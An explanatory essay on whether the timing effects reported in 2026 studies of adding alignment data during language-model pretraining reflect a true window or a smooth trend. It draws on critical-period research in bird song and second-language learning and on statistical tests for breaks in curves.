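# How to tell a genuine training-stage window from a smooth trend in model studies

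## What it means to claim that a training stage is a window

A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge amount of text that its developers feed it in a planned order over weeks or months. Alignment means trying to make the model act on the values and limits that people intend for it. Most alignment work happens at the end of training, but in 2026 several research groups added alignment material earlier and compared different times for adding it.

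Three studies support different times for intervening during training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues favour starting with the very first token (a word or a piece of one). In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues often got the safest models, under ordinary sampling of answers, by waiting until 20 to 60 percent of the first training stage had passed. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues got most of the benefit from material added only in about the last tenth.

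These studies used different material and different tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict. It is less clear whether any of them found a window or a smooth trend. A window is a bounded stretch of training in which the same input has a markedly larger lasting effect than it does before or after. In a smooth trend, the effect changes gradually with timing, and there is no point at which the relation between timing and effect itself changes. Finding that one of three scores is the highest doesn't distinguish the two, because that happens whatever the underlying curve. Minder and colleagues remark that timing effects in models "might resemble critical periods in vision". The comparison is useful because people who study language learning have argued about windows and trends since the 1960s.

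### How developers train a language model

A model is a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a short stage on long documents. The result was a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turned it into an assistant using example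 conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for answers that pass a check. The whole sequence took about 56 days for the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, including only nine for post-training.

Midtraining is the most vaguely defined stage. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *ReMiT* (2026) associates it with a shift to better, more specialised text and a simultaneous drop in the learning rate from its plateau to nearly zero. The alignment studies also define it differently. Minder and colleagues use the term for the last part of pretraining, while the learning rate is falling. Tice and colleagues run a separate stage of 50 billion tokens after 500 billion tokens of pretraining,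 and they restart the learning rate.

*ReMiT* also calls midtraining "a natural window" for teaching a model to reason. There the word means a convenient slot in the training schedule, which exists because developers put it there. A window in the stronger sense is defined by how the model responds to training, and it need not start or end where the schedule changes.

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Researchers can later resume from a checkpoint and train the model differently from that point on. Tice and colleagues, for instance, started their midtraining-only models from the same pretraining checkpoint as their baseline, so the models shared all their training up to that point and it had to be run only once.

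In these three studies, an alignment intervention is a change to the training text. Sam and colleagues used harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, along with invented exchanges in which an assistant declines a harmful request. Tice and colleagues generated millions of articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AI systems that face a tempting bad option and turn it down. Minder and colleagues had a model write short first-person comments (53 tokens on average) on what it was reading, and added them to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. To find out when in training such text should appear, the researchers train several models that receive it at different points, then test them, for example by counting how often each model complies with harmful requests.

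Each of those models is expensive to train. Tice and colleagues put a single run at about 20,000 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and they could not afford to repeat runs with a new random starting point. So timing studies test only a few moments. Sam and colleagues introduced their material at 0, 20 and 60 percent of pretraining, and Minder and colleagues compared the beginning, the end, and both. Nearly any curve can fit three points.

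### Where the idea of a critical period came from

The idea of a window began with research on animals. Research in the 1950s established that birds learn their songs, and *Analogies of human speech and bird song* adds that they learn fastest in an early juvenile stage. *Rapid encoding of an internal model for imitative learning* describes an unusually clear case. Young zebra finches had a single session with a tutor's song at 35, 45 or 60 days of age, then lived out of earshot of other birds until day 90. As adults, those tutored at 45 days scored 30.2 on average for similarity to the tutor's song, those tutored at 35 days scored 26.6, and those tutored at 60 days scored 16.4. Birds that never had a session scored 17.0, which is the level expected by chance.

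So the same input had a lasting effect at one age and none at another, which is the pattern the word "window" describes. The groups were small, with ten to twelve birds each, and the 35-day result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Three ages are also too few to show how fast the window closed. The ability may have disappeared overnight or declined gradually over the two weeks between day 45 and day 60.

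Later work on birds found that critical periods are less tightly timed than the first researchers thought. *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* reports that intense contact with a live tutor, rather than a tape recording, can greatly extend the period, and that the preferred term is now "sensitive phases". Canaries, starlings and parrots can learn new sounds all their lives.

The neurologist Wilder Penfield and his co-author Lamar Roberts brought the concept of a critical period into the study of human language in 1959, and Eric Lenneberg refined it eight years later. Lenneberg's claim, as Vanhove (2013) recounts it in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, was narrower than the popular version. He held that people must acquire language between the age of two and puberty, when he believed the two halves of the brain divide their functions. His evidence came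 mostly from first-language learning in deaf children, feral children, and children with serious cognitive impairments. His claim concerned the automatic learning that comes from living among speakers. He accepted that adults could still learn a foreign language, though with much conscious effort and usually less success.

Second-language researchers then adopted the hypothesis and produced several versions of it. Some end the period at age 12, others at 15, 16 or 18, and some end it at 12 months for the sounds of a language. Vanhove complains, fairly, that this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because evidence against one version does not rule out the others.

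*The Critical Period Hypothesis for L2 Acquisition* cites a distinction that the neuroscientist Eric Knudsen drew in 2004 between sensitive and critical periods. In a sensitive period, experience has a particularly strong effect on the brain for a limited time. A critical period is a sensitive period in which that experience is essential for normal performance and its effects are irreversible. Many linguists use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is worth keeping for models, because showing that alignment text works better than usual at some stage is a much weaker finding than showing that it hardly works at all after that stage.

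People who start a second language early in life, live among its speakers and keep using it for years tend to end up better at it than people who start later. Vanhove, who rejects the critical period, calls this undisputed. The finding does not carry over to school lessons, where the conditions are quite different, although people often cite it in favour of teaching languages early. Researchers disagree about the shape of the early starters' advantage and about its cause.

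### Four curves

To see the shape, researchers plot final attainment against starting age. Final attainment is the level a learner reaches after enough years that further exposure adds little, and starting age is the age at which the learner first met the language. Nobody directly observes learning ability, which is how much a person gains from one unit of input at a given moment, so final attainment serves as a stand-in. *Plasticity, Variability and Age in Second Language Acquisition and Bilingualism* (Birdsong, 2018) sets out four candidate shapes, three of them named after the letter or figure they resemble.

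| Curve | As starting age rises, final attainment | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | declines at the same rate throughout | none |
| "Stretched L" | declines, then stays flat | one |
| "Stretched 7" | stays flat, then declines | one |
| "Stretched Z" | stays flat, declines, then stays flat again | two |

A break is where the slope or level of the curve changes. The drawings are idealised, and Birdsong warns that real data give softer corners and shallower slopes.

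Each curve fits a different causal explanation. We would expect the stretched L if learning ability falls while the brain matures and then stops falling, so that starting at 25 or at 45 should make little difference. The stretched 7 fits the everyday notion of a window of opportunity, in which anyone who starts early enough does well and each further year of delay makes the outcome worse, without levelling off. The Z combines the early plateau of the 7 with the later levelling off of the L. A straight line suggests causes that operate throughout life, such as a slow decline in attention, with no year playing a special role.

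Which part of the curve counts as the critical period depends on the curve's shape. It is the flat top of the 7 but the slope of the L, where starting age matters. Birdsong notes that some authors mean only the peak of receptiveness, whereas he counts everything from the first rise in receptiveness until it has levelled out. Two researchers could therefore agree on every point of a stretched Z and still put the end of the critical period years apart, one at the first corner and one at the second.

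Studies have reported all of these shapes. In an earlier survey, which Vanhove summarises, Birdsong found each of the three bent curves in the literature and judged the straight line the most convincing. Birdsong's 2018 review lists several stretched 7s. The corner is at a starting age of 10 to 12 in an online grammar survey of 669,498 people by Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, at 5 in a test of how 94 bilinguals process German participles, and at 27.5 in a study of 61 Spanish speakers who had learned English. If development closes a window, the corner should match some known milestone of development, and 27.5 is hard to reconcile with any account based on puberty. A defender can reply that different parts of language have different critical periods. Birdsong finds that appealing but thinks it is hard to turn into a single account, because the curves also vary with the learner's first language,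 exposure and motivation.

Robert DeKeyser, a leading defender of the critical period, wrote in a passage that Vanhove quotes that a strong negative correlation between starting age and final attainment across the lifespan "is not evidence for a critical period". If test scores fell by exactly one point for every year of delay from birth to age sixty, the correlation would be minus one, the strongest possible, but the decline would be the same at every age. For a critical period, DeKeyser requires a break, an age after which the decline is much weaker or "clearly due to different reasons".

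Curve-fitting can't test the second half of that condition, because one cause could take over from another halfway along while the curve stayed perfectly straight. Data can contradict the first half, which is why Vanhove bases his own test on it.

The same reasoning applies to models if we replace starting age with the share of training already completed. A finding that alignment text works better the earlier or later it appears in training is a correlation of the kind DeKeyser set aside. A window also requires a break in the trend, and a window in the middle of training requires a break on each side.

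### What a delay costs

The difference between a window and a smooth trend matters to anyone deciding when to act. Nobody can make up later for missing a window in the strict sense. The finches that heard the tutor at 60 days, for example, gained nothing from a session that would have shaped their song at 45 days. On a smooth trend, the effect shrinks gradually with delay, and a developer can weigh that loss against the convenience of waiting.

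Minder and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to add deep values to a model after pretraining. If that difficulty reflects a window at the start of training, a company that has a finished base model but has done no alignment work has to start over. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, stress that late insertion works on an existing model and lets a team try several versions without full retraining. Based on the running times that Ettinger and colleagues give for the larger Olmo 3 model, and their price of $2 per chip-hour, repeating pretraining would cost nearly $2 million and repeating midtraining about $74,000.

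The kind of window also affects how long a developer can wait. On a stretched L, any delay before the corner adds to the loss, which is complete by the corner, so further delay makes no difference. With a stretched 7, the developer loses nothing by waiting until the corner but should not wait longer. A smooth trend can also involve a larger loss than a window does, since a steep straight line can fall further over a whole pretraining run than a shallow step does at its single break.

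## Why a curve of final results does not show when learning ability changed

The stretched L, 7 and Z all describe final attainment. Researchers can test attainment, but they can't observe learning ability, which is what the theories behind these shapes are about. The starting age at which attainment begins to fall may not be the age at which learning ability changes, because a language takes years to learn and a person's final level depends on all of those years. So if attainment is flat up to a starting age of 10 and falls after that, it doesn't follow that something happens to learners when they turn 10.

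In *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker explain the problem with a hypothetical case. Suppose that learning ability collapses at 15 and that full mastery takes ten years. Someone who starts at 5 finishes just in time, but someone who starts at 6 has only nine years before the collapse, and someone who starts at 7 has eight. Final attainment therefore declines with starting age from 5 onward, even though ability does not change until 15.

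Suppose the ability to learn a language drops to nothing at age 15, and each year of learning before then brings a tenth of full mastery. Someone who starts at 8 then reaches 70 percent, someone who starts at 12 reaches 30 percent, and someone who starts at 15 or later learns nothing. Plotted against starting age, final mastery is flat until 5, falls steadily to zero at 15, and stays there. The curve has corners at 5 and 15, although ability changed only at 15, and a researcher could not tell from the plot alone which corner marks the change.

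Good results are also hard to interpret. If people who start at 9 reach the level of native speakers, they learned fast enough to get there, but they may have learned more slowly than people who started at 3. Hartshorne and colleagues compare this to two runners who both finish a race but may have run at different speeds.

Learning ability can be measured more directly by giving children and adults the same lessons and seeing who learns more. When researchers have done this in laboratories and in the first months of immersion programmes, the adults have learned more, perhaps because they use conscious strategies and draw on their first language. The children's advantage, whatever its cause, only shows up over years.

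### The 2018 model

Hartshorne and colleagues tried to work backwards from test scores to ability. They assumed that people learn grammar according to this formula:

g(t) = 1 − exp(−∫ E·r dt), integrated from the starting age to the current age t

Here g(t) is the learner's command of grammar at age t, from 0 for none to 1 for complete command. The term r is learning ability, which the paper calls the learning rate, though it is unrelated to the learning rate in model training. E is a discount for experience, since some people encounter less English per year than others. For children who grew up with English and another language, the fitted value of E was 63 percent of the value for monolinguals.

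The integral adds up E times r since first exposure. The exponential term is the part of the grammar the learner has not yet mastered, and equal amounts of effective exposure shrink it by the same proportion. Learning is therefore quick at first and slows as less remains to be learned.

Ability stays at a constant value, r₀, up to an age tc. After that it falls along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

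r(t) = r₀ × [1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α(t − tc − δ)))]

The parameter α sets how steep the fall is, and δ moves its midpoint earlier or later. The two pieces don't have to meet at tc. For example, if δ is zero, ability halves immediately at tc. If α and δ are both large, ability barely changes at tc and falls later.

The same formula can also produce the opposite of the example above, a smooth decline in ability that looks like a window. Let ability be 0.3 a year at birth and fall in a straight line to zero at age 60, with E equal to 1 and everyone learning until 60. Someone who starts at birth ends at practically 1. Starting at 20 still gives 0.98, but starting at 30 gives 0.89 and starting at 40 gives 0.63. A plot of these results would look close to a stretched 7 with its corner in the twenties, although ability had been declining steadily since birth. In simulations by Hartshorne and colleagues,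 a steady decline from infancy and a sudden drop in late adolescence also produced attainment curves that nobody could tell apart.

Solving this problem required data from people at every stage of learning, not only at the end. Take two groups who both began English at 10, one tested at 15 and the other at 25. The gap between their scores reflects what people learn in those ten years. With enough such comparisons across many starting ages, researchers can check whether everyone's progress slows at the same age or after the same number of years of learning.

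They calculated that this would require several hundred thousand people, so they built an online grammar quiz that took less than ten minutes and ended by guessing the player's native language and dialect of English. People shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook. After exclusions, 669,498 participants remained. Each had reported their age, the languages they grew up with, when they started learning English and how long they had lived in an English-speaking country. The analysis used 95 questions on which native speakers of thirteen dialects mostly agreed.

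The best-fitting version of the model kept ability constant until 17.4 years and had it decline from then on. It explained 89 percent of the variation in average scores (R² = 0.89) on data held back from the fitting. A version in which ability never changed reached 0.66, and a version with a single step down and no further decline reached 0.70. The estimated age at which the decline began was also similar for easy and hard grammar, at 17.3 years for the questions that the youngest native speakers had already mastered and 18.2 for the rest.

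The same people's results also gave the usual curve of final attainment against starting age. Among those with at least 30 years of English, final attainment barely fell until a starting age of about 12 for people who had learned it in an English-speaking country, and about 9 for people who had learned it elsewhere, and then fell steeply. The steep fall in attainment therefore began between five and eight years before the estimated drop in ability, much as in the invented case.

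The gap is this wide because learning takes so long. Native speakers' scores kept rising until about age 30, though most of the gain came in the first 10 to 20 years. Earlier studies assumed learners had finished after 3 to 15 years, depending on the study, so some of the scores they plotted as final were probably still rising.

### The dispute over the drop at 17.4

The estimate depends on which ability curves the model can represent. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, checked this by fitting the 2018 function to a series of made-up ability curves. The function fit abrupt drops well but sometimes fit smooth declines poorly, and it tended to produce drops that were too sharp. This bias matters because the original paper's main result was a sharp drop.

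They replaced the function with two sigmoids joined where they cross, which can fit both smooth and abrupt curves. They also tried a second way of scoring the quiz that accounts for each question's difficulty, and they added 461,903 people who had taken it since, for a total of 1,131,401. (The abstract gives 466,607 more, but that doesn't match the total.) They defined the critical age as the age at which ability has fallen to 95 percent of its starting value.

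| Ability function | Scoring | Critical age | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joined sigmoids | weighted by question | 17.9 | 17.0 to 18.6 |
| 2018 function | weighted by question | 18.3 | 17.5 to 18.6 |
| Two joined sigmoids | share correct (log odds) | 18.0 | 17.0 to 19.3 |
| 2018 function | share correct (log odds) | 18.3 | 17.7 to 19.4 |

All four versions fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90. The new function could have produced a gentle slope beginning in childhood but did not. I find this convincing evidence against the claim that the 2018 function created the drop.

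It is a less independent test because more than half of the people were the same, everyone took the same quiz, and both functions use a single ability curve for all learners.

Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) challenge that last assumption in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*. They refitted the model to the 2018 data separately for each group of learners. A continuous version, with no jump in ability, fitted better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people who had moved to an English-speaking country early. The version with a jump fitted better only for people who had learned English outside English-speaking countries, with the jump at 18.6 years, and for later immersion learners, with the jump at 19.0. The researchers conclude that a single critical age for everybody is an artefact, and they attribute the two remaining jumps to schooling and other changes in how people live at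 that age.

Chen and Hartshorne's paper defends the 2018 result on some of the points this reanalysis raises, but it was published a little over three months earlier and is not a reply. Hartshorne and colleagues had also explained why they did not split the data by native language: too many combinations of age and starting age would have had few or no people. This is less of a problem when the data are split into a handful of large groups.

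The formula provides a better defence. Early starters have learned most of the grammar by 17, so a later drop in ability has little left to affect. If ability is 0.17 a year and halves at age 17.4, a native speaker reaches 0.98 by age 30 instead of 0.99, while someone who started at 15 reaches 0.77 instead of 0.92. A real break could easily go unnoticed in the native speaker's scores. But then early starters' scores can't be evidence for a break either, so the case for a drop in late adolescence depends on the people who started later.

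For those people, the two sides roughly agree that progress slows at 18 or 19, but they disagree about why. Fitting the model can't resolve this, because E and r enter the formula only as a product. The model also holds E constant for life, so if people leave school at 18 and encounter half as much English from then on, the change will appear in the fit as a halving of ability.

Hartshorne and colleagues accept that the drop could reflect social changes at 17 or 18, such as starting work. Chen and Hartshorne reply to the related suggestion that people who start later are less likely to make English a main language. In their data, the share of people who call English a primary language falls smoothly as starting age rises, with no jump in the late teens. Schooling could still explain the drop, because people leave school at a certain age regardless of when they started English, and a chart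 arranged by starting age would not show that change.

The quiz data therefore give good evidence that late learners gain less English per year from about age 18. They do not show whether those learners also gain less from each hour of English, which is what a drop in learning ability means. A decline that starts this late is hard to explain by a change in early childhood or at puberty. Girls also reach puberty earlier than boys, but they did not show an earlier decline.

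### A training run in which ability never changes

The same formula applies to a training run if we measure time as the percentage of training completed. As an invented example, suppose r is 0.05 per percent of training throughout, E is 1, and the intervention, whenever it starts, continues until training ends.

| Start of intervention | Training left | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.99 |
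| 20% | 80% | 0.98 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.63 |

The model was equally able to learn at every moment, and late starts did worse only because they left less time. Even so, the final results hardly change for starts in the first fifth of training, then fall faster and faster for later starts. This looks like a window that starts to close some time after 20 percent of training.

Someone who knew that the formula was correct could undo the distortion by taking the negative logarithm of the part not yet learned. This gives 5, 4, 2 and 1 for the four runs, so each percent of delay lowers it by exactly 0.05, which is the constant ability we started with. This method requires a known ceiling and extremely precise scores. If the first run had scored just one percentage point lower, the estimate of ability during the first fifth of training would have been about a tenth of the true value.

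A simpler approach is to give every model the intervention for the same 20 percent of training, starting at different points. If learning ability stays constant and the model forgets nothing afterwards, the final result is 0.63 wherever that stretch begins. Real models may forget, and they have more time to do so after an early intervention.

Constant learning ability can't explain every timing result. When an intervention runs to the end of training, the formula always predicts that the earliest start works best, but Sam and colleagues often got their safest models by starting later.

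### How a steady process can produce a jump

A curve of results can make a change in ability appear at the wrong time, or where there was none. It is also a mistake to conclude from a jump in results that the learner has switched to a different way of learning. Thiessen, Girard and Erickson (2016), in *Statistical learning and the critical period*, argue against theories of this kind, in which children have a language-learning mechanism that adults have lost.

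One of their examples is the growth of vocabulary in small children. The average child learns to say about 30 new words between 12 and 16 months, and more than 100 over the next four months. A simulation by the psychologist Bob McMurray produced the same acceleration without the new, specialised word-learning mechanism that some researchers use to explain it. It required only that a child learn many words in parallel and that the difficulty of the words follow a bell curve, with few very easy words and many of middling difficulty.

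Suppose a word takes 100 hearings to learn on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and a child hears all words equally often. After 60 hearings of each, the child knows about 2 percent of the words. After 80 it knows 16 percent, and after 100 it knows half. Each hearing contributed as much as the one before, but the child learned many words at around the same time because most of them needed a similar number of hearings.

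Their other main example, entrenchment, is closer to a critical period. In simulations with neural networks, early learning settles into a stable form that helps with later material of the same kind and interferes with material that contradicts it. Thiessen and colleagues see something similar in infants. Most English content words are stressed on the first syllable. Babies under seven months don't use this to find where words begin, but they start to once they know enough words. The habit makes English easier to follow but slows them down in a language that puts the stress elsewhere.

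With entrenchment, the learner gains less from the same input than before, so a window could close even though the mechanism stays the same. In the vocabulary example, the learner does not change. A break in the results is consistent with both cases and with the switch of mechanism that Thiessen and colleagues reject.

The account given by Thiessen and colleagues is far from proven. They call it a promissory note, and much of the evidence that experience changes this kind of learning comes from artificial languages in the laboratory. They also accept that experience can't be the whole explanation, because adults who meet their first language late learn it worse than children do, even though they have no earlier language to interfere. They therefore add changes in memory, attention and the brain's flexibility as people mature.

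The distinction between ability and mechanism matters for language models because pretraining uses the same basic procedure throughout. An abrupt change in the effect of alignment text during pretraining could mark a real window without any change in how the model learns, if what the model had already learned made the same text less effective from then on.

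## Testing whether a curve has a break

It is hard to show that a curve has a break, even when a study measures only final attainment and not learning ability. Scores scatter so widely around any trend that it is easy to see a break where there is none. Researchers on language learning have compared the averages of age groups, compared correlations within age groups, and fitted lines that can bend. Only the fitted lines test for a break, and even they mislead when researchers look at the data to choose where the line bends.

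### Group averages

In the most influential early study, Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport (1989) recruited 46 people who had grown up speaking Chinese or Korean and had moved to the United States between the ages of 3 and 39. Each participant listened to 276 English sentences and judged whether each one was grammatical (design described in Birdsong and Vanhove, 2016, *Age of second language acquisition*).

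In one analysis, Johnson and Newport grouped people by age of arrival (3 to 7, 8 to 10, 11 to 15, and 17 to 39) and compared average scores. The youngest group did not differ significantly from native speakers, and they took this as a sign that the curve starts with a flat stretch. But the youngest group was so small that, by Vanhove's calculation, the comparison had an 80 percent chance of missing a medium-sized difference.

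Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam made the same inference in 2009 from native listeners' ratings of accents in five age groups. They placed the major change in adolescence because the two childhood groups did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did the two adult groups. Suppose instead that average ratings fall by six points from each group to the next, and that a difference must reach about six points to be significant. Each neighbouring pair then has a roughly even chance of differing significantly. In some studies, only the pairs around adolescence will do so, and a steady decline will look like a sudden drop.

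Grouping also discards information, since it treats someone who arrived at 17 the same as someone who arrived at 39. Comparing averages can show that early starters do better than late ones, which nobody disputes.

### Correlations

Johnson and Newport also calculated the correlation between age of arrival and test score. It was −0.87 among the 23 people who had arrived by 15 and −0.16 among the 23 who had arrived at 17 or later. They concluded that learning ability declines until puberty and then stays low.

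A correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A break is a change in the slope, b, which is the number of points lost per year of delay. The two are related as follows, where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread:

b = r × (sd of scores / sd of starting ages)

The correlation r equals the slope b times the spread of starting ages divided by the spread of scores. If late starters' scores vary more for reasons unrelated to age, their correlation will be weaker even if each year of delay lowers their scores by the same amount as it does for early starters. For example, suppose scores fall by 2 points a year in both groups, and starting ages have a standard deviation of 4 years in both. If individual scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 4 points in the early group and 20 in the late group, the correlations are −0.89 and −0.37.

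Late starters' scores often do vary more. Vanhove suggests that this is because their schooling, motivation and opportunities to use the language differ more.

DeKeyser, Alfi-Shabtay and Ravid (2010) relied on correlations in their study of 76 Russian speakers who had emigrated to North America and 62 who had emigrated to Israel. They predicted that the slope would flatten between adolescence and adulthood in both places. Within each sample, they compared people who had arrived before 18, from 18 to 40, and after 40. In North America, the correlation was −0.80 overall but weaker in every group. A single straight line would also produce weaker correlations within groups, because each group covers a narrower range of ages. The middle column below shows roughly the correlations that one line with the overall slope and scatter would produce if ages were evenly spread within each group.

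| Age of arrival, North America | Correlation expected from one straight line | Correlation found |
|---|---|---|
| under 18 | −0.27 | −0.69 |
| 18 to 40 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| over 40 | −0.56 | −0.27 |

The middle group is just where a straight line would put it. The early group has a stronger correlation than expected, either because its slope is steeper or because its scores scatter less, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which. The differences between the groups' correlations are also small for samples of this size. A standard test for comparing two correlations gives z = 1.1 for the under-18s against the middle group in North America and 0.3 in Israel, both below the 1.96 needed for significance.

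DeKeyser defended the method in a later commentary. He argued that the correlation over the whole lifespan is meaningless because it can hide quite different patterns at different ages (Simpson's paradox). He is right that a strong overall correlation does not rule out a break. But testing for a break requires comparing slopes at different ages, and he again compared correlations.

He also points out that after his team controlled for age at testing, the correlation stayed strong for people who arrived before 18 and was far from significant for those who arrived between 18 and 40. In North America, these adjusted correlations were −0.71 and −0.17. Vanhove attributes at least part of this gap to the sampling. Age of arrival and age at testing were more closely correlated in the older North American groups than in the youngest, and an adjusted correlation shrinks when the two ages are very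 closely correlated. For example, if both ages correlate with the score at −0.6, the adjusted correlation is −0.43 when they correlate with each other at 0.5, but only −0.12 when they correlate at 0.95.

### Fitting a line that may bend

Piecewise regression tests the slope directly. It fits this equation:

y = a + b·x + d·max(x − c, 0) + error

Here y is the score, x is the starting age and c is the age at the break. Up to c, each year of delay changes the score by b. After c, the last term adds d to the slope, so each year changes the score by b + d. If d is zero, the line is straight. The two segments meet at c, so modelling a sudden jump in level would require one more term.

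The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it has an extra parameter. The F-test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce:

F = (RSS of straight line − RSS of bent line) / (RSS of bent line / (n − 3))

RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the line, and n is the number of people. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) instead give each model a score, and lower is better. Both scores combine a measure of how badly the model fits with a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 for AIC and the natural logarithm of n for BIC, so BIC is stricter in all but tiny samples.

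Vanhove applied this method to the data of DeKeyser and colleagues. He read the points off their published scatterplots, and DeKeyser confirmed that these were practically identical to the original data. He first set the break at 18, the age used in the original study, then tried every age from 5 to 19 and kept the one that fit best.

| Sample | Break | Slope before | Slope after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
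| North America | 18, fixed | −2.40 | −1.07 | 0.07 |
| North America | 16, best fit | −2.86 | −1.08 | 0.047 |
| Israel | 18, fixed | −1.21 | −1.23 | 0.98 |
| Israel | 6, best fit | +2.62 | −1.25 | 0.62 |

With the break at age 18, the North American slope flattens by more than half, but the F-test does not reach significance. The Israeli data have no visible bend. Their best-fitting break is at age 6, with scores apparently rising before then, but that slope has a standard error of 7.67 and is too imprecise to interpret. Vanhove concludes that a straight line describes both samples adequately.

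Vanhove is slightly too strict with the North American result. DeKeyser and colleagues had predicted a flattening, and researchers who predict the direction of a change can usually halve the p-value, which here would make it about 0.035. Vanhove rejects this on the grounds that F-tests are already one-tailed. But when an F-test is for one extra parameter, F is the square of a t statistic, so its p-value covers changes in either direction. Even the halved value is modest evidence, and the other of the two samples did not support a flattening.

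The Israeli result is also weaker evidence for a straight line than it looks. Only 17 people in that sample had arrived before age 18, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their slope runs from about −2.45 to 0.03. That range includes both the steep early slope in the North American data and a slope of zero. Treating the result as proof of a straight line would repeat the mistake made with group averages.

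AIC favours the North American break at age 16 (642.3 with the break, 644.4 without), but BIC narrowly favours the straight line (651.6 with the break, 651.4 without). The gap between AIC and BIC shows that these figures include only one extra parameter for the bent line, the change in slope, and don't count the choice of age 16. If the age is counted too, AIC is practically tied (644.3 with the break, 644.4 without) and BIC favours the straight line by 4.5.

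### The cost of searching for the best break

The F-test has the same problem as the information criteria. Its p-value is correct if the researcher chose the break before seeing the data. Even when the true relation is straight, chance makes the points bend a little somewhere, and a search finds the place where they bend most. Testing that place as if it had been chosen in advance produces too many false positives.

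Five independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Tests of neighbouring breaks use the same data and overlap heavily, so the inflation is smaller, but there is no simple formula for it. Vanhove (2014), in *Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models*, measured it by simulation, as follows:

1. Fit a straight line to the real data.
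2. Generate artificial scores from that line, with the same amount of scatter and the same starting ages, and cut off any that fall outside the possible range of the test.
3. Search the artificial data for the best break between 5 and 19 and record its p-value.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the p-value is at least as low as the one from the real data.

All the artificial datasets came from curves without a break, but the search still found a significant break in 13.5 percent of those modelled on the Israeli data and about 10.4 percent of those modelled on the North American data. Correcting for this raises the p-value for the North American break at 16 from 0.047 to 0.098, and the p-value for Israel from 0.62 to 0.96.

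Vanhove did not correct his original F-test for having searched for the best break, as Birdsong and Vanhove acknowledge in a note. This omission worked against his own conclusion, because the uncorrected test produced the only significant result in favour of a critical period. In an earlier draft, he had miscalculated the best breaks and found nothing significant in the North American data. That error supported his conclusion, and he did not question the result until a colleague spotted the mistake.

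Simulating from the straight line is a form of bootstrap. The sup-F test similarly computes F for every candidate break, takes the largest value, and compares it with the distribution of largest values that straight-line data would produce. A third method comes from the statistician Robert Davies. Piepho and Ogutu (2003) apply it to piecewise regression in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression*. They explain that standard theory fails because a straight line has no break. When d is zero, every value of c gives the same line, so the data contain no information about c. Davies's method uses how much the test statistic rises and falls as the candidate break moves to calculate an upper limit on the chance that a straight line would produce so high a peak.

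A researcher who never runs a search can still need the correction. Vanhove points out that picking the most promising corner from a plot and then testing it has the same effect as a search, because different data would have suggested a different corner. For example, *Developmental changes in brain activation during novel grammar learning in 8-25-year-olds* fitted a flexible curve to the scores of 165 people learning an artificial grammar, found that it levelled off at 15 or 16, and then estimated the exact position of the break. That estimate gives the position of a break if there is one, but doesn't test whether there is one.

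Researchers can also search over the shape of the curve. Veríssimo, Heyer and colleagues (2017), in *Selective Effects of Age of Acquisition on Morphological Priming*, tested how quickly Turkish-German bilinguals recognised a German verb after a related word had flashed up for a twentieth of a second. They compared AIC for three curve shapes, with the break at successive ages, and arrived at the stretched 7 with its corner at age 5 mentioned earlier. A correction for such a search has to cover all the shapes and ages tried.

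Even when a break is estimated correctly, the curve after it may not be flat. *A Data‐Driven Approach to the Issue of ‘Catching Up With Monolinguals’* uses an algorithm to find the amount of exposure beyond which more exposure no longer predicts how well multilingual children know a language. The algorithm requires that the slope after the break not differ significantly from zero. If there are few children beyond the break, the data could easily meet that criterion even though scores are still rising with exposure.

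### Two million answers from the census

Testing for a break can be difficult even with a large sample. In *Critical Evidence*, Hakuta, Bialystok and Wiley (2003) used 1990 US census answers from 2,016,317 native speakers of Spanish and 324,444 of Chinese, all of whom had lived in the country for at least ten years. The census asked them to rate their English on a five-point scale, from speaking none to speaking only English. Such ratings are crude, but in a check on 652 Spanish-speaking adults they correlated at 0.52 with a written test and 0.54 with an oral one.

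The researchers predicted each person's rating from education and age of immigration, then added break terms that let the line change slope and jump in level at either age 15 or age 20. Age of immigration added 0.063 to the share of variance explained (R²) for Spanish speakers and 0.093 for Chinese speakers. The break terms never added more than 0.0043. Hakuta and colleagues concluded that the ability to learn a language declines steadily and has no critical period.

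Their own estimates for Spanish speakers are less clear-cut. With the break at 15, each year of delay lowers the rating by 0.046 before that age and by 0.018 after it. That is a 60 percent drop, the kind of flattening DeKeyser requires. The break adds little to R² because a straight line nearly matches a gently bent one, and because people of the same age and education differ widely in how they rate their English. Among Chinese speakers the slope hardly changes at 15, going from −0.026 to −0.024.

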